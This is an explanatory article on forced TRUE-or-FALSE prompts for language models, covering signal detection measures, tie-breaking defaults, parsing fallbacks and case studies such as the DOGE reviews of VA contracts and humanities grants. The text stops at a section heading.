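# Forced TRUE-or-FALSE answers from language models: always-answer rules, tie-breaking defaults and false positives

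## Binary verdicts, their two errors and the threshold between them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are often used to sort items such as social media posts or abstracts of medical papers. The user asks a question about an item and requests a one-word answer, TRUE or FALSE. TRUE usually means that the item has the property the user is looking for. The wording of the request affects how often the model gives each answer, and therefore which mistakes it makes.

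In a typical case described on OpenAI's community forum, a developer wanted to separate advertisements from other social media posts, and had a test set that was half advertisements. With a neutral prompt, the larger models of the time tended to answer False whenever a post was not perfectly clear, while the smaller ones tended to answer True. So the developer added "if you are uncertain, always prefer True" for the large models, and told the small ones to prefer False. The model behind ChatGPT needed a much stronger instruction. Its final prompt asked for True on "the slightest indication" of a promotion, and even then slightly fewer than half of the verdicts were True. Milder wordings gave about 80% False.

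This is one person's anecdote about models that OpenAI has long since replaced, so it doesn't show which way a current model leans. But the prompt combined two instructions that people often write together and that do different things. An always-answer rule allows only the two verdicts, with no "unclear" and no refusal. People write it because a program has to read the output or a yes-or-no decision has to follow. A tie-breaking default names the verdict to give when a case is ambiguous, meaning that the information or definition given does not settle it, or that informed people disagree about it. The developer seems to have added the default both to offset the models' lean and to send doubtful posts to a person, since the prompt described True as a way to "let humans have a look". Someone would then spend a moment reading a post wrongly marked True, whereas nobody would see one wrongly marked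 False.

The developer judged each wording by the share of True answers and aimed for half. This is a weak test because flipping a coin would also label about half of the posts as advertisements. Finding out whether the added sentence helped requires counting right and wrong verdicts separately for each kind of post.

### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

Suppose that a model sorts 400 posts, of which 100 really are advertisements, with these (invented) results:

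| | Model answers TRUE | Model answers FALSE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives | 100 |
| Other post | 60 false positives | 240 true negatives | 300 |
| Total | 140 | 260 | 400 |

In these names, the second word gives the verdict and the first indicates whether it was correct. The names are easy to confuse when the verdicts themselves are TRUE and FALSE. A false positive is an answer of TRUE that should have been FALSE, and a false negative is an answer of FALSE that should have been TRUE, in this case a missed advertisement.

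Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of truly positive items that the model answers TRUE, here 80 out of 100, or 0.80. Specificity is the share of truly negative items that it answers FALSE, 240 out of 300, also 0.80. The false positive rate is the share of truly negative items that it answers TRUE, 60 out of 300, or 0.20, so it always equals one minus specificity. Each of these rates is calculated from one row of the table. Precision is calculated from the TRUE column, as the share of TRUE answers that are correct, 80 out of 140, or 0.57. Prevalence is the share of all items that are truly positive, 100 out of 400, or 0.25.

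The difference between rows and columns matters in practice. As *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains, statisticians generally treat sensitivity and specificity as stable for a given test, while precision (in medicine, positive predictive value) changes with prevalence. Written out, the relation is

precision = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate).

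On a test set like the developer's, with 200 advertisements and 200 other posts, the same imaginary model produces 160 true positives and 40 false positives. Its precision is now 0.80, with no change to the model or the prompt. A half-and-half test set overstates the precision any classifier will have on a feed where advertisements make up less than half of the posts.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 320 out of 400 here, but it does not distinguish between the two kinds of error. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from When2Call, a benchmark that tests whether models call an external tool when appropriate. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, reached balanced accuracies (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even where it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini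 called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. The similar scores don't show that gemma-2-9b needs to call the tool more often and Phi-3.5-mini less often.

### Evidence, threshold and d'

Signal detection theory is the standard way to separate how readily a classifier answers TRUE from how well it tells positives from negatives. It took its modern form in the early 1950s, in statistics and psychophysics (the experimental study of perception). In the textbook example, a listener has to say whether a faint tone was present.

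In signal detection theory, each item gives the classifier some amount of evidence for TRUE. Truly positive items give more on average, but the amounts vary, so a graph of them shows two overlapping hills, with negatives on the left and positives on the right. The classifier answers TRUE whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. The share of the right-hand hill beyond the threshold is the sensitivity, or hit rate, and the share of the left-hand hill beyond it is the false positive rate, or false alarm rate. Moving the threshold left raises both rates, and moving it right lowers them. Getting more hits and fewer false alarms at once requires reducing the overlap between the hills.

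Two numbers summarise the picture. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(0.50) = 0, z(0.80) = 0.84 and z(0.20) = −0.84. The first number, d', measures discrimination as the distance between the peaks of the two hills in standard deviations. At zero, the classifier cannot tell positives from negatives. The second, c (for criterion, the theory's word for the threshold), is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the hills. A negative c means a lean toward TRUE, which psychologists call liberal, and a positive c means a lean toward FALSE, which they call conservative. Many authors call d' "sensitivity", which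 is different from the sensitivity in the table above, and some leave out the minus sign in c, which swaps the meaning of positive and negative values.

The model in the table had a hit rate of 0.80 and a false alarm rate of 0.20. That gives d' = 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 and c = 0, so the model has no lean. If the threshold moves half a standard deviation to the left, to c = −0.5, and the hills stay where they are, then z(hit rate) = d'/2 − c = 0.84 + 0.5 = 1.34, which is a hit rate of about 0.91. For false alarms, z = −d'/2 − c = −0.84 + 0.5 = −0.34, which is a rate of about 0.37. The model now catches about eleven more of every hundred advertisements and wrongly flags about seventeen more of every hundred other posts, but it is no better at telling the two apart, because d' is still 1.68.

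Accuracy can make one person's memory look better than another's when only their thresholds differ. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) compares two imaginary people who try to recognise faces they have seen before. The first gets 84% of the old faces and 84% of the new ones right. The second says "old" far more freely and gets 98% of the old faces right but only 50% of the new ones, for an average of 74%. d', which measures how well they tell old faces from new, is about 2 for both, but their thresholds differ by one standard deviation.

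### Whether wording moves the threshold

Instructions can shift the threshold in people. Wixted describes telling participants in a memory test to say "new" only if they are sure as a standard way to get liberal answers. The instruction "if you are uncertain, always prefer True" closely resembles this. Stanislaw and Todorov report a similar result for juries, where the definition of reasonable doubt that jurors hear affects their willingness to convict but not their ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. They also mention that radiologists learned to go through all images with a liberal threshold first, and then re-examine the positive ones with a conservative threshold. The forum developer's plan had the same two stages, with the model as first reader and a person as second.

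A language model's evidence is easier to observe than a juror's, because the model assigns a probability to every possible next word before it produces one. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six models whether German texts came from a human or an AI. The study scored the evidence for each text as the log-probability of the answer "AI" minus that of the answer "human". The natural threshold is zero, where the two answers are equally likely. On this view, adding a sentence to the prompt that changes every text's score by the same amount is equivalent to shifting the threshold.

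Laubrock tested this account by adding a sentence to the prompt that put the share of AI texts at either 20% or 80%. Raising the figure from 20% to 80% moved c in 48 of 72 comparisons, every time toward "AI". In the other 24, the model was already giving nearly all texts the same answer, so c had no room to move. The average change in c over all 72 was 1.19. Discrimination also changed, by 0.14 on average and in no consistent direction. The threshold account therefore held approximately. It held best for base models, which have not been trained as assistants. Their scores shifted by nearly the same amount for every text. In assistant models, the shift varied considerably from text to text, which can change the order in which a model ranks the texts. Most people who write TRUE-or-FALSE prompts use assistant models, so I would treat "the prompt moves the threshold" as only a good first approximation.

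Refusals follow a similar pattern. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) found that adding a default for uncertain cases to already explicit instructions lowered the average response bias (c) of 13 models from 0.435 to 0.363, while discriminability (d') was nearly unchanged.

The formulas also assume that the two hills are bell curves of equal width. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this on three models answering factual questions at seven temperature settings (temperature controls how random the choice of words is). The assumption failed in all 42 conditions. For the two assistant models, the hill for correct answers was often more than one and a half times as wide as the hill for incorrect ones. Temperature was also a poor stand-in for the threshold, because raising it changed the measured discrimination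 as well as c. Cacioli uses the theory to measure performance and does not claim that a language model literally weighs evidence as a listener does.

If the score distributions for positives and negatives differ in width, a change of threshold alone can look like a change in ability. Suppose the negatives' distribution is 0.6 times as wide as the positives', with a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20. Lowering the threshold until the false-alarm rate reaches 0.37 raises the hit rate only to about 0.87. The usual formula, which assumes equal widths, then gives d' = 1.48, down from 1.68, although the distributions have not moved. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that testing this assumption requires graded ratings, not just TRUE and FALSE answers. A model's log-probabilities can serve as those ratings. A small drop in d' after a change of prompt is therefore weak evidence that the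 prompt made the model worse at the task.

Values of c from different benchmarks do not share a scale, as Dong and colleagues note, because c is zero at the midpoint between the distributions for positive and negative items in one particular test set. Comparing two prompts on the same items avoids this problem. Another problem arises when a model answers TRUE to every positive item, because its hit rate is then 1 and z is infinite. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to the numbers of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the numbers of positive and negative items, before calculating the rates.

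### Two meanings of "forced choice"

Psychologists use the term "forced choice" for a different task from answering under an always-answer rule. In a two-alternative forced-choice experiment, the observer gets two stimuli in each trial and has to say which one contains the signal. The forum developer could do the same by showing the model two posts, exactly one of them an advertisement, and asking which it is. The model would only have to pick the post with more evidence of being an advertisement, so it would not need a threshold. As long as the observer does not favour one position over the other, the share of correct choices measures discrimination alone. With d' = 1.68 and hills of equal width, the model in the table would pick the right post in about 88% of pairs, whatever its threshold for single posts.

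Psychologists call asking about one post at a time a yes/no task, and the threshold matters a great deal in such tasks. A person watching for extremely dim lights may truthfully answer "no, I saw nothing" on every trial, yet be reliably right when asked whether the light was at the top or the bottom of the screen. Similarly, a model that answers FALSE to every post may still have more evidence for TRUE on the advertisements than on other posts.

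In this yes/no setting, an always-answer rule makes the model give one verdict on each post, without the option of saying "unclear". The model still has a threshold between yes and no, whether or not the prompt mentions one.

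## What happens to unclear cases when only TRUE or FALSE is allowed

Suppose a café posts a photograph of a cake with the caption "Finally got the glaze right". The post may be an advertisement, or the baker may just be pleased with the cake. A person sorting posts could set it aside or ask whether a business's own photographs count. A model under an always-answer rule must answer TRUE or FALSE, even though the best answer would be "it depends on what counts". The post doesn't settle the question, so the answer may depend on the model's general lean toward TRUE or FALSE, the phrasing of the question, or a stray word in the caption. The answer also gives no sign that this case was less clear than a post that reads "20% off all cakes this weekend".

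A model may still give another answer when a prompt allows only TRUE or FALSE. Some programs prevent this by deleting every candidate for the next word except those two and rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to one. Suppose that, without this restriction, the model would begin its reply to the cake post with "It" (as in "It depends") 97% of the time, TRUE 2% and FALSE 1%. After rescaling, TRUE has a probability of two thirds and FALSE one third. If the program always takes the likelier word, the post gets TRUE on every run, so repeating the question wouldn't reveal the uncertainty either.

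Items can be unclear for different reasons, which need different fixes. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, a workshop paper, separates ambiguity, where the instruction leaves out needed context, from vagueness, where a concept such as "stereotype" has no good definition. People who write "if ambiguous, answer TRUE" usually mean both. Two reviews the US government carried out in 2025 show the difference fairly well, since the model lacked information in one and a definition in the other.

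### Missing information: the Veterans Affairs contracts

In February 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to review their contracts within 30 days. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for military veterans, had tens of thousands of contracts. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group then run by Elon Musk, brought in Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of health care or government. On his second day, Lavingia finished a first version of a program that used OpenAI models to mark contracts as "munchable", meaning that the VA could cancel them. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the code and prompts and published an analysis of them.

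The program made two passes over each contract. In the first, the model extracted details such as the contract number and total value. In the second, it judged whether the contract was munchable, mainly by whether it directly supported patient care. In both passes the model received only the first 10,000 characters of the document, about 2,500 words, and the opening pages of these contracts held little more than summary information. OpenAI's models could take more than 50 times as much text, but Lavingia said the VA had a contract only for an older model.

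For one contract, the model labelled every field "not found" and still marked the contract munchable. The reason it gave was a lack of evidence of "essential medical procedures or direct clinical support", along with an assumption that the contract covered administrative or similar services. The contract actually paid to maintain ceiling lifts for moving patients at several VA medical centres, and its full text described the lifts as critical safety devices.

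The model's stated reason fits the way Lavingia set up the question, though it may not be the real cause of the verdict. Contracts were kept off the list for supporting patient care, so there was no reason to keep off a contract that the model had no information about. If the prompt had told the model to spare every contract unless the text showed that it was administrative, the same empty record could easily have led to the opposite verdict. Nothing in ProPublica's account suggests that the prompt contained a sentence like "if ambiguous, answer munchable", but requiring evidence of patient care seems to have had much the same effect.

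Another part of the same prompt supports this reading. Lavingia also told the model to mark contracts related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), without defining the term, and the model marked very few for that reason. Procurement experts told ProPublica that the first few pages of a contract were very unlikely to mention such things. A contract needed evidence of a link to DEI to be flagged, but it needed evidence of a link to patient care to avoid being flagged, so the missing pages led to few flags under the DEI criterion and many under the patient-care one. Whether an always-answer rule pushes unclear cases toward TRUE or FALSE therefore depends on which answer requires evidence.

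Some of the doubtful flags did not come from missing text. The model marked several contracts for internet service at VA offices as munchable, in one case because the service was "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care". It had correctly identified what the contract was for, but the prompt included no guidance on which support services a hospital cannot do without. Nearly every justification contained some form of the phrase "direct patient care".

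ProPublica also found that the only clarifications added to the prompt to address earlier mistakes concerned cases in which the model had flagged too little. Lavingia guessed that one of them dated from a session in which someone at DOGE complained that the program was "not being aggressive enough". Someone looking for savings tends to notice a missed cut sooner than a mistaken one. In signal detection terms, each correction for a missed cut probably lowers the threshold for flagging, and if nobody collects the wrong flags with equal care, no corrections raise it again.

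The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts, according to a companion article by ProPublica. Lavingia admitted that the program had made mistakes and said, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." But he said that the VA had terminated no contract "without human review". VA employees received the list with the munchable contracts at the top. The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, called the review a "commonsense precedent" and said that contracting experts and senior staff went over each decision several times. ProPublica found that the VA had since cancelled at least two dozen contracts on the list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in developing cancer treatments, but could not determine the total.

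Human review could have caught the ceiling-lift mistake, because anyone who opened the contract would have seen it. Review works less well when reviewers have little time. VA staff said that in an earlier round, before Lavingia's program existed, employees sometimes had little time to defend a contract, and one recalled getting just a few hours. One email from that period limited the defence to 255 characters. A reviewer with so little time needs to know whether a flag came from reading a contract or from an empty record. The label "munchable" didn't show this, although the program had the information in a row of fields that all read "not found". Reporters chose these examples because they were striking, so the examples show how an unclear case can go wrong, but not how often this happened.

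### An undefined category: the humanities grants

In March 2025, two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, searched for connections with DEI in grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the US agency that funds research, museums and archives in subjects such as history and literature. Fox gave ChatGPT the descriptions of 1,162 grants and asked of each, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The reply had to begin with "Yes." or "No.", followed by a brief explanation, and stay under 120 characters. The American Council of Learned Societies later sued over the result of this review and published the evidence, including the prompt (ACLS, 2026).

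The executive orders that DOGE was carrying out did not define DEI, according to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Fox testified that the prompts did not define it either and that Fox did not know how ChatGPT interpreted it, the Miami Herald (2026) reported.

According to the court filings, DOGE selected more than 1,000 grants as supposedly involving DEI. *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum’s HVAC* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives more exact figures from the same documents. Of the 1,163 grants that DOGE ran through ChatGPT, ChatGPT flagged 1,057 (91%) and DOGE kept 42, so at least 64 grants lost their funding without a flag. That agrees with the plaintiffs' account, in which DOGE moved on from the DEI list to other Biden-era grants that didn't match the new administration's priorities. In all, DOGE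 terminated more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million.

The prompt behind the 91% had no tie-breaking default, but it did include the words "at all". A tie-breaking default tells the model how to answer borderline cases without changing the category, whereas "at all" widens the category. The memorandum lists official rationales for termination that amounted to the grant being about a "Black lawyer" or a "woman writer". On most readings of the word, a book about a Black lawyer does relate to diversity in some way, so "Yes" answers the question the model was given, and the case may not have been unclear. Allowing "unclear" as an answer would have changed little for grants like these. Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *Court Strikes Down Grant Terminations Driven by DOGE Review Process*, a law firm's summary of the ruling, notes the court's observation that many grants counted as DEI simply because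 they involved women, minority communities or historically underrepresented groups.

The always-answer rule mattered more in borderline cases, where a connection could be found only by looking for one. Rogelberg found 11 grants for heating, ventilation and air conditioning in the spreadsheet, two of them flagged. One would have paid the High Point Museum in North Carolina $349,000 to replace an ageing system. ChatGPT's explanation was that better preservation served the goal of access for "diverse audiences". The other was for the Shelburne Museum in Vermont, and the explanation was environmental sustainability. ChatGPT answered "No" to most grants of this kind, and a phrase or two in the descriptions may have set the two exceptions apart.

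Giving the verdict first may have made such explanations worse. A language model writes from left to right, so once it has written "Yes.", it is likely to follow with a reason for yes, even a weak one. A model that works through the case in hidden text before replying is less prone to this, but in either case the short explanation did not serve as a check on the verdict.

Nobody can calculate how many of the 1,057 flags were wrong, because that requires knowing which grants should have got a "No". The 91% is only the share of Yes answers, just as the forum developer's target of half was only a share of True answers. Suppose that a strict definition of DEI covered 300 of the 1,163 grants and that ChatGPT flagged all of them. It would then also have flagged 757 of the other 863, for a false positive rate of 0.88. If a looser definition covered exactly the 1,057 flagged grants, the same output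 would have a false positive rate of zero. Until people agree on which grants should be labelled DEI, whether ChatGPT "over-flagged" depends on how the question is interpreted as well as on the model's answers.

Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, provided the closest thing to a second opinion. He wrote to Fox that many of the listed projects were "harmless when it comes to promoting DEI", and that the decision was DOGE's. DOGE cancelled most of them anyway, partly to reduce the deficit, according to McDonald. This review therefore also had a person in the loop who knew the subject and disagreed with many of the verdicts, but he did not make the final decision.

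In May 2026, Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in Manhattan, held that the mass termination of humanities grants violated the First Amendment and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection (McMahon, 2026, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*). She also held that it was *ultra vires*, or beyond legal authority, because DOGE officials had made the decisions without any power from Congress. The government had defended the terminations as a lawful way of carrying out the president's directives. The ruling permanently bars the government from enforcing them, as Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* reported.

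The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any sorting by viewpoint. McMahon rejected that argument in a passage that the SDNY Blog reproduces. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, and there had been no "meaningful review" of whether the explanations made sense. The court decided the case on constitutional law and on who held the authority, so the ruling isn't a finding about the accuracy of yes-or-no prompts. A prompt that sorted the grants perfectly by viewpoint would have met the same objection.

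### Several defensible answers

Some items stay unclear even with the full text and a careful definition. For example, whether a sarcastic comment is toxic can depend on how the reader interprets its tone, and a sensible person may find either answer acceptable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies how such items affect judge models, which are language models used to grade text, often the output of other models. People normally compare a judge model's ratings with human ratings before relying on it. Both sets of ratings usually come from forced-choice questions, in which the rater must pick a single answer.

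The alternative is to ask the rater to mark every answer that could reasonably apply. The paper calls the marked answers a response set. For a yes-or-no question, the response set can be only Yes, only No, or both. A forced-choice question allows only the first two, so raters who would have marked both must choose Yes or No.

In the paper's own illustration, 30% of raters consider both answers reasonable and, when forced, half of them pick Yes and half No. Suppose that another 20% accept only Yes and the remaining 50% accept only No. The forced-choice result is then

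share answering Yes = 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.35

share answering No = 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.65

The 35% and 65% alone aren't enough to work out how many raters were torn. The split would be the same if no rater were torn and 35% firmly believed in Yes, or if every rater were torn and 35% happened to settle on Yes. Guerdan and colleagues prove more generally that, under their model of how raters choose, the response sets can be recovered from forced choices if and only if the question has as many options as there are possible response sets. Collecting more forced-choice ratings doesn't help, because none of them record whether the rater was torn.

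This matters when someone acts on the ratings. A moderator who wants to remove any comment that at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic should remove this one, since 20% plus 30% of raters accept Yes. But the forced-choice vote is 65 to 35 for No, so the comment stays up. The raters decided the doubtful cases, and the moderator, who has to live with the consequences, had no say in them.

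A tie-breaking default would recover part of what is lost. If every rater followed the instruction "if both answers are reasonable, answer Yes", then 50% would answer Yes, and a Yes would mean that Yes was at least defensible. Raters who found only Yes reasonable would still give the same answer as those who found both answers reasonable, but everyone would follow the same written rule for doubtful cases instead of a private one. The paper's first recommendation is to go further and specify the task fully, for instance with a clearly defined "Maybe".

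To see how much the private rules differ between models, the researchers gave eight commercial models 11 rating tasks, on properties such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. Each model rated every item ten times in the forced-choice format and ten times in the response-set format. From this the researchers estimated how often a model that gave the negative answer when forced would also have given the positive one if allowed to mark both. (For the imaginary raters above, that is 0.15 out of 0.65, or 23%.) On the fluency of summaries, the estimates ranged from 10% for one model to 53% for another. So when the second model was forced to choose and answered "not fluent", it would also have accepted "fluent" about half the time.

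Such differences can change how judge models rank. On a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with people's forced-choice ratings, and Mistral Small came seventh out of eight. When the models were measured against response sets instead, Mistral Small came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 30% worse at reproducing human decisions about which texts to filter out. On a summary fluency task, choosing the judge by one standard forced-choice measure increased the error in the estimated share of fluent texts by 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1.

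These last figures are uncertain because the datasets contained only forced-choice ratings from people. The researchers had to construct the human response sets by assuming various rates at which people who picked the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. They took the range of rates from the models. When the assumed rate was below roughly 20 to 30%, the best of the forced-choice measures did almost as well as the response-set measure, so the 30% is close to a worst case. The differences among the models are more reliable, because the researchers collected both kinds of rating from them. All eight models are now old, and anyone choosing a judge today would have to take new measurements. The paper suggests doing this with a small sample, since about 100 items rated in both formats were enough to correct most of the distortion.

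### Taking away the "Unknown" option

The steps at the start of this section assume that a model allowed to answer only TRUE or FALSE will do so. Ling, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Boundary*, tested something close to this with 1,240 logic problems. Each problem gives some facts and a statement, and the facts either prove the statement, disprove it or leave it open. Half of the problems were open. The full prompt offered all three answers. A second version left out the answer for open problems and the hint that the facts might be insufficient, and asked for "1 or 2".

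The table gives the percentage of problems each model got right. For an open problem, the right answer was still "unknown", even when the prompt no longer offered that option.

| Model | Open problems, "unknown" offered | Open problems, "unknown" left out | Settled problems, "unknown" offered | Settled problems, "unknown" left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 76 | 8 | 21 | 61 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 48 | 63 | 38 |
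| Llama-3.1-8B | 86 | 87 | 18 | 9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52 | 80 | 40 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67 | 60 | 37 | 31 |

The always-answer rule worked as intended only on GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest of the five models. Its correct "unknown" answers nearly disappeared, and it called most of the open problems proved or disproved instead. It also did much better on problems that the facts do settle, perhaps because it could no longer answer "unknown" to those. The case for an always-answer rule is that if a model uses "unclear" to avoid deciding, forbidding that answer will produce some correct verdicts that would otherwise be missing, though it will also produce arbitrary verdicts on items that really are unclear.

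The other four models still answered "unknown" to many open problems after that option was removed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o did so more often than when it was allowed, and both also got fewer of the settled problems right. The experiment doesn't show why, but both remaining options were worded in terms of "clear" evidence, which may have made it more obvious that neither applied.

Part of the pattern may also come from the scoring. Ling and colleagues sorted the replies by searching for keywords and had GPT-4o label any reply without one. In the version with missing options, the keyword search failed on 35% of Claude's replies and 6% of GPT-4o's. Some of the "unknown" answers are therefore GPT-4o's interpretation of another model's free text. Scoring alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 8% and 80%, however, so offering only two options in a prompt does not reliably limit replies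 to those two.

### Defaults set in code

Researchers can send replies that don't fit the format to a second model, but most programs immediately turn each reply into TRUE or FALSE, often with one line of code that nobody regards as a decision. A common version records FALSE unless the reply begins with "TRUE", so it records FALSE for a refusal, an empty reply after a lost connection, "Unclear", and "The answer is TRUE". Another version records TRUE unless the reply contains the word "false", so it records TRUE for all of these replies. A program that looks for "true" anywhere in the reply records TRUE for "It is not true that this post is an advertisement".

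Each of these lines is a tie-breaking default, but it sits outside the prompt and takes effect when the reply is unreadable, whether or not the item was ambiguous. Programmers sometimes choose the fallback on purpose, as in a study of literature screening that coded failed outputs as "include". Perhaps more often, it results from how the programmer happened to write the test.

The effect on the error rates can be as large as that of a change of wording. Take 100 advertisements and 300 other posts again, and suppose that the model refuses to judge ten of each. On the rest it has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.20, so it answers TRUE to 72 of the 90 remaining advertisements and to 58 of the 290 remaining other posts. The code then fills the gaps:

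| What the code records for a refusal | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| FALSE | 72 of 100 = 0.72 | 58 of 300 = 0.19 |
| TRUE | 82 of 100 = 0.82 | 68 of 300 = 0.23 |

Sensitivity differs by ten points depending on a line that the model never sees. Someone comparing two prompts could think one gets more accurate answers from the model when it only gets fewer unreadable replies.

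Failures are also unlikely to be spread evenly. Very long documents can exceed length limits, and violent or sexual text is more likely to trigger a refusal. In a program that screens for dangerous content, the model may refuse mostly on items that should be TRUE, and a fallback of FALSE would then let through some of the worst of them. The failure in the Veterans Affairs program was milder. An extraction step found nothing, and the code passed the empty record to the next step as if it were a contract.

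A program that stores failures as a separate value doesn't have to label them TRUE or FALSE. If the output must be binary, the program can at least keep the raw reply and count how many verdicts came from the fallback. If that count differs between two prompts, or between the positive and negative items of a test set, some of the difference in verdicts comes from the code.

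## The pull toward yes or no that models bring with them

A model has an answer bias, a general lean toward TRUE or FALSE, before anyone writes a tie-breaking default, so the default either adds to that bias or offsets it.

Suppose two models separate advertisements from other posts equally well, with a d' of 1.68, but one leans toward FALSE (c = 0.5) and the other toward TRUE (c = −0.5). Suppose also that adding "if ambiguous, answer TRUE" to both prompts lowers c by 0.5 in each.

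| | Sensitivity before | False positive rate before | Sensitivity after | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model leaning toward FALSE | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Model leaning toward TRUE | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.97 | 0.56 |

The default cancels the first model's bias toward yes or no. The second model catches only about six more of every hundred advertisements but wrongly flags roughly twenty more of every hundred other posts.

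Leans of this size occur on factual questions. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, tested 12 models with downloadable weights on simple yes/no questions, such as whether 2 plus 4 equals 6. "Yes" was the right answer to half of them, but all 12 models leaned moderately toward "no". In their worst example, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave the same answer to about 91% of a set of reading questions and got only 59% right. When they subtracted each answer's average score from its score on every question, accuracy rose to about 88%, so the model could already tell most of the cases apart. Larger models and those trained as assistants usually leaned less.

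### Verdict, word and position

When a model answers "no" to "Do you approve? Answer yes or no", it rejects the proposal, produces the word "no" and picks the second option. A model that answers "no" too often could be biased toward any of these. Changing the answer labels might help if the bias is toward the word, but not if the model tends to reject whatever the question proposes.

Huang (2026) set out to separate these effects in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*. The study gave 20 moral dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted dying and the redistribution of wealth, to ten frontier models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. The models ran in 23 configurations, which differed mainly in how much reasoning the request called for, and answered 1.35 million requests. In each dilemma, one course of action causes harm or breaks a moral rule for the greater good. The study varied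 how it asked about that action while keeping the story the same. The main results cover 18 dilemmas, because some models refused to answer two about a vet.

The basic measurement is a flip pair, two versions of a question that differ in one respect. One version asks "Do you approve?" of the course and the other "Do you oppose?", so "yes" endorses the course in the first version and "no" endorses it in the second. Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses the course when "yes" does so, and p₋ the probability when "no" does so. The bias is

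b = p₊ − p₋

The value of b is the share of "yes" answers to the first question plus the share to the second, minus one. A model that endorses the course equally often under both wordings, say 70% of the time, has b = 0, however strong its opinion. A model that always says "no" has b = −1, because it never endorses the course in the first version and always does in the second.

The flip pair alone can't separate the effect of the word from the effect of its position, so Huang also varied the order, with "yes or no" in some prompts and "no or yes" in others. Half the sum of the two values of b is the word effect, and half the difference is the position effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off had b = −0.91 when "yes" came first, which splits into −0.70 for the word and −0.21 for the position. Its b was therefore about −0.49 when "no" came first. These values of b mean the model said "yes"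 about 5% of the time when that word came first and about 25% when it came second.

Even with the order balanced, a pull toward "yes" could be toward the word or toward the affirmative verdict. To separate the two, Huang replaced the words with letters, using "A" for yes and "B" for no, or the reverse, and varied the order and the approve/oppose wording as before. Any pull toward yes that remains after averaging over all these versions is toward the affirmative verdict itself. Huang calls this verdict attachment, and it also runs from −1 to +1.

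| Model, reasoning off | b with "yes" first | Word effect | Position effect | Pull toward affirmative verdict, with letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

The two Claude models had a strong pull toward the word "no" and toward the last option, but almost none toward rejecting the course. GPT-5.6-Luna would pass an ordinary test that swaps the question and the order, yet it chose the affirmative verdict about 71% of the time when the answers were labeled with letters. It also favored the affirmative verdict with other labels, such as 1 and 2 or plus and minus signs. Since "yes" is also an affirmative verdict, something in the yes/no format presumably offsets this pull. Replacing yes and no with A and B to remove a word bias would make Sonnet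 4.5 more balanced but Luna less balanced.

Both contrasting cases rest on incomplete data. For Sonnet 4.5, Huang could read only 81% of the yes/no replies as a "yes" or "no", and only 43% of the matched sets of four questions had four readable answers. The letter version had usable sets for just 11 of the 18 dilemmas. These gaps cast little doubt on the direction of a word effect as large as −0.70, but its exact size is uncertain.

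The caveat about Luna is more serious. Huang first reversed the questions by changing one verb, "approve", to "oppose". In a follow-up, Huang instead rewrote the whole question to ask about the opposite course of action. Luna's verdict effect with letters then fell from +0.42 to +0.13, with an interval that included zero, and a word effect of −0.29 appeared where there had been almost none. Sonnet 4.5's word effect grew from −0.70 to −0.85. The size of each effect therefore depends on how the opposite question is phrased, and for Luna, so does which effect is larger.

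Not every configuration had a clear bias. After correction for the number of comparisons, 20 of the 23 still had at least one component that differed meaningfully from zero. In the other three, the largest component was below 0.06.

### Where a model is nearly undecided

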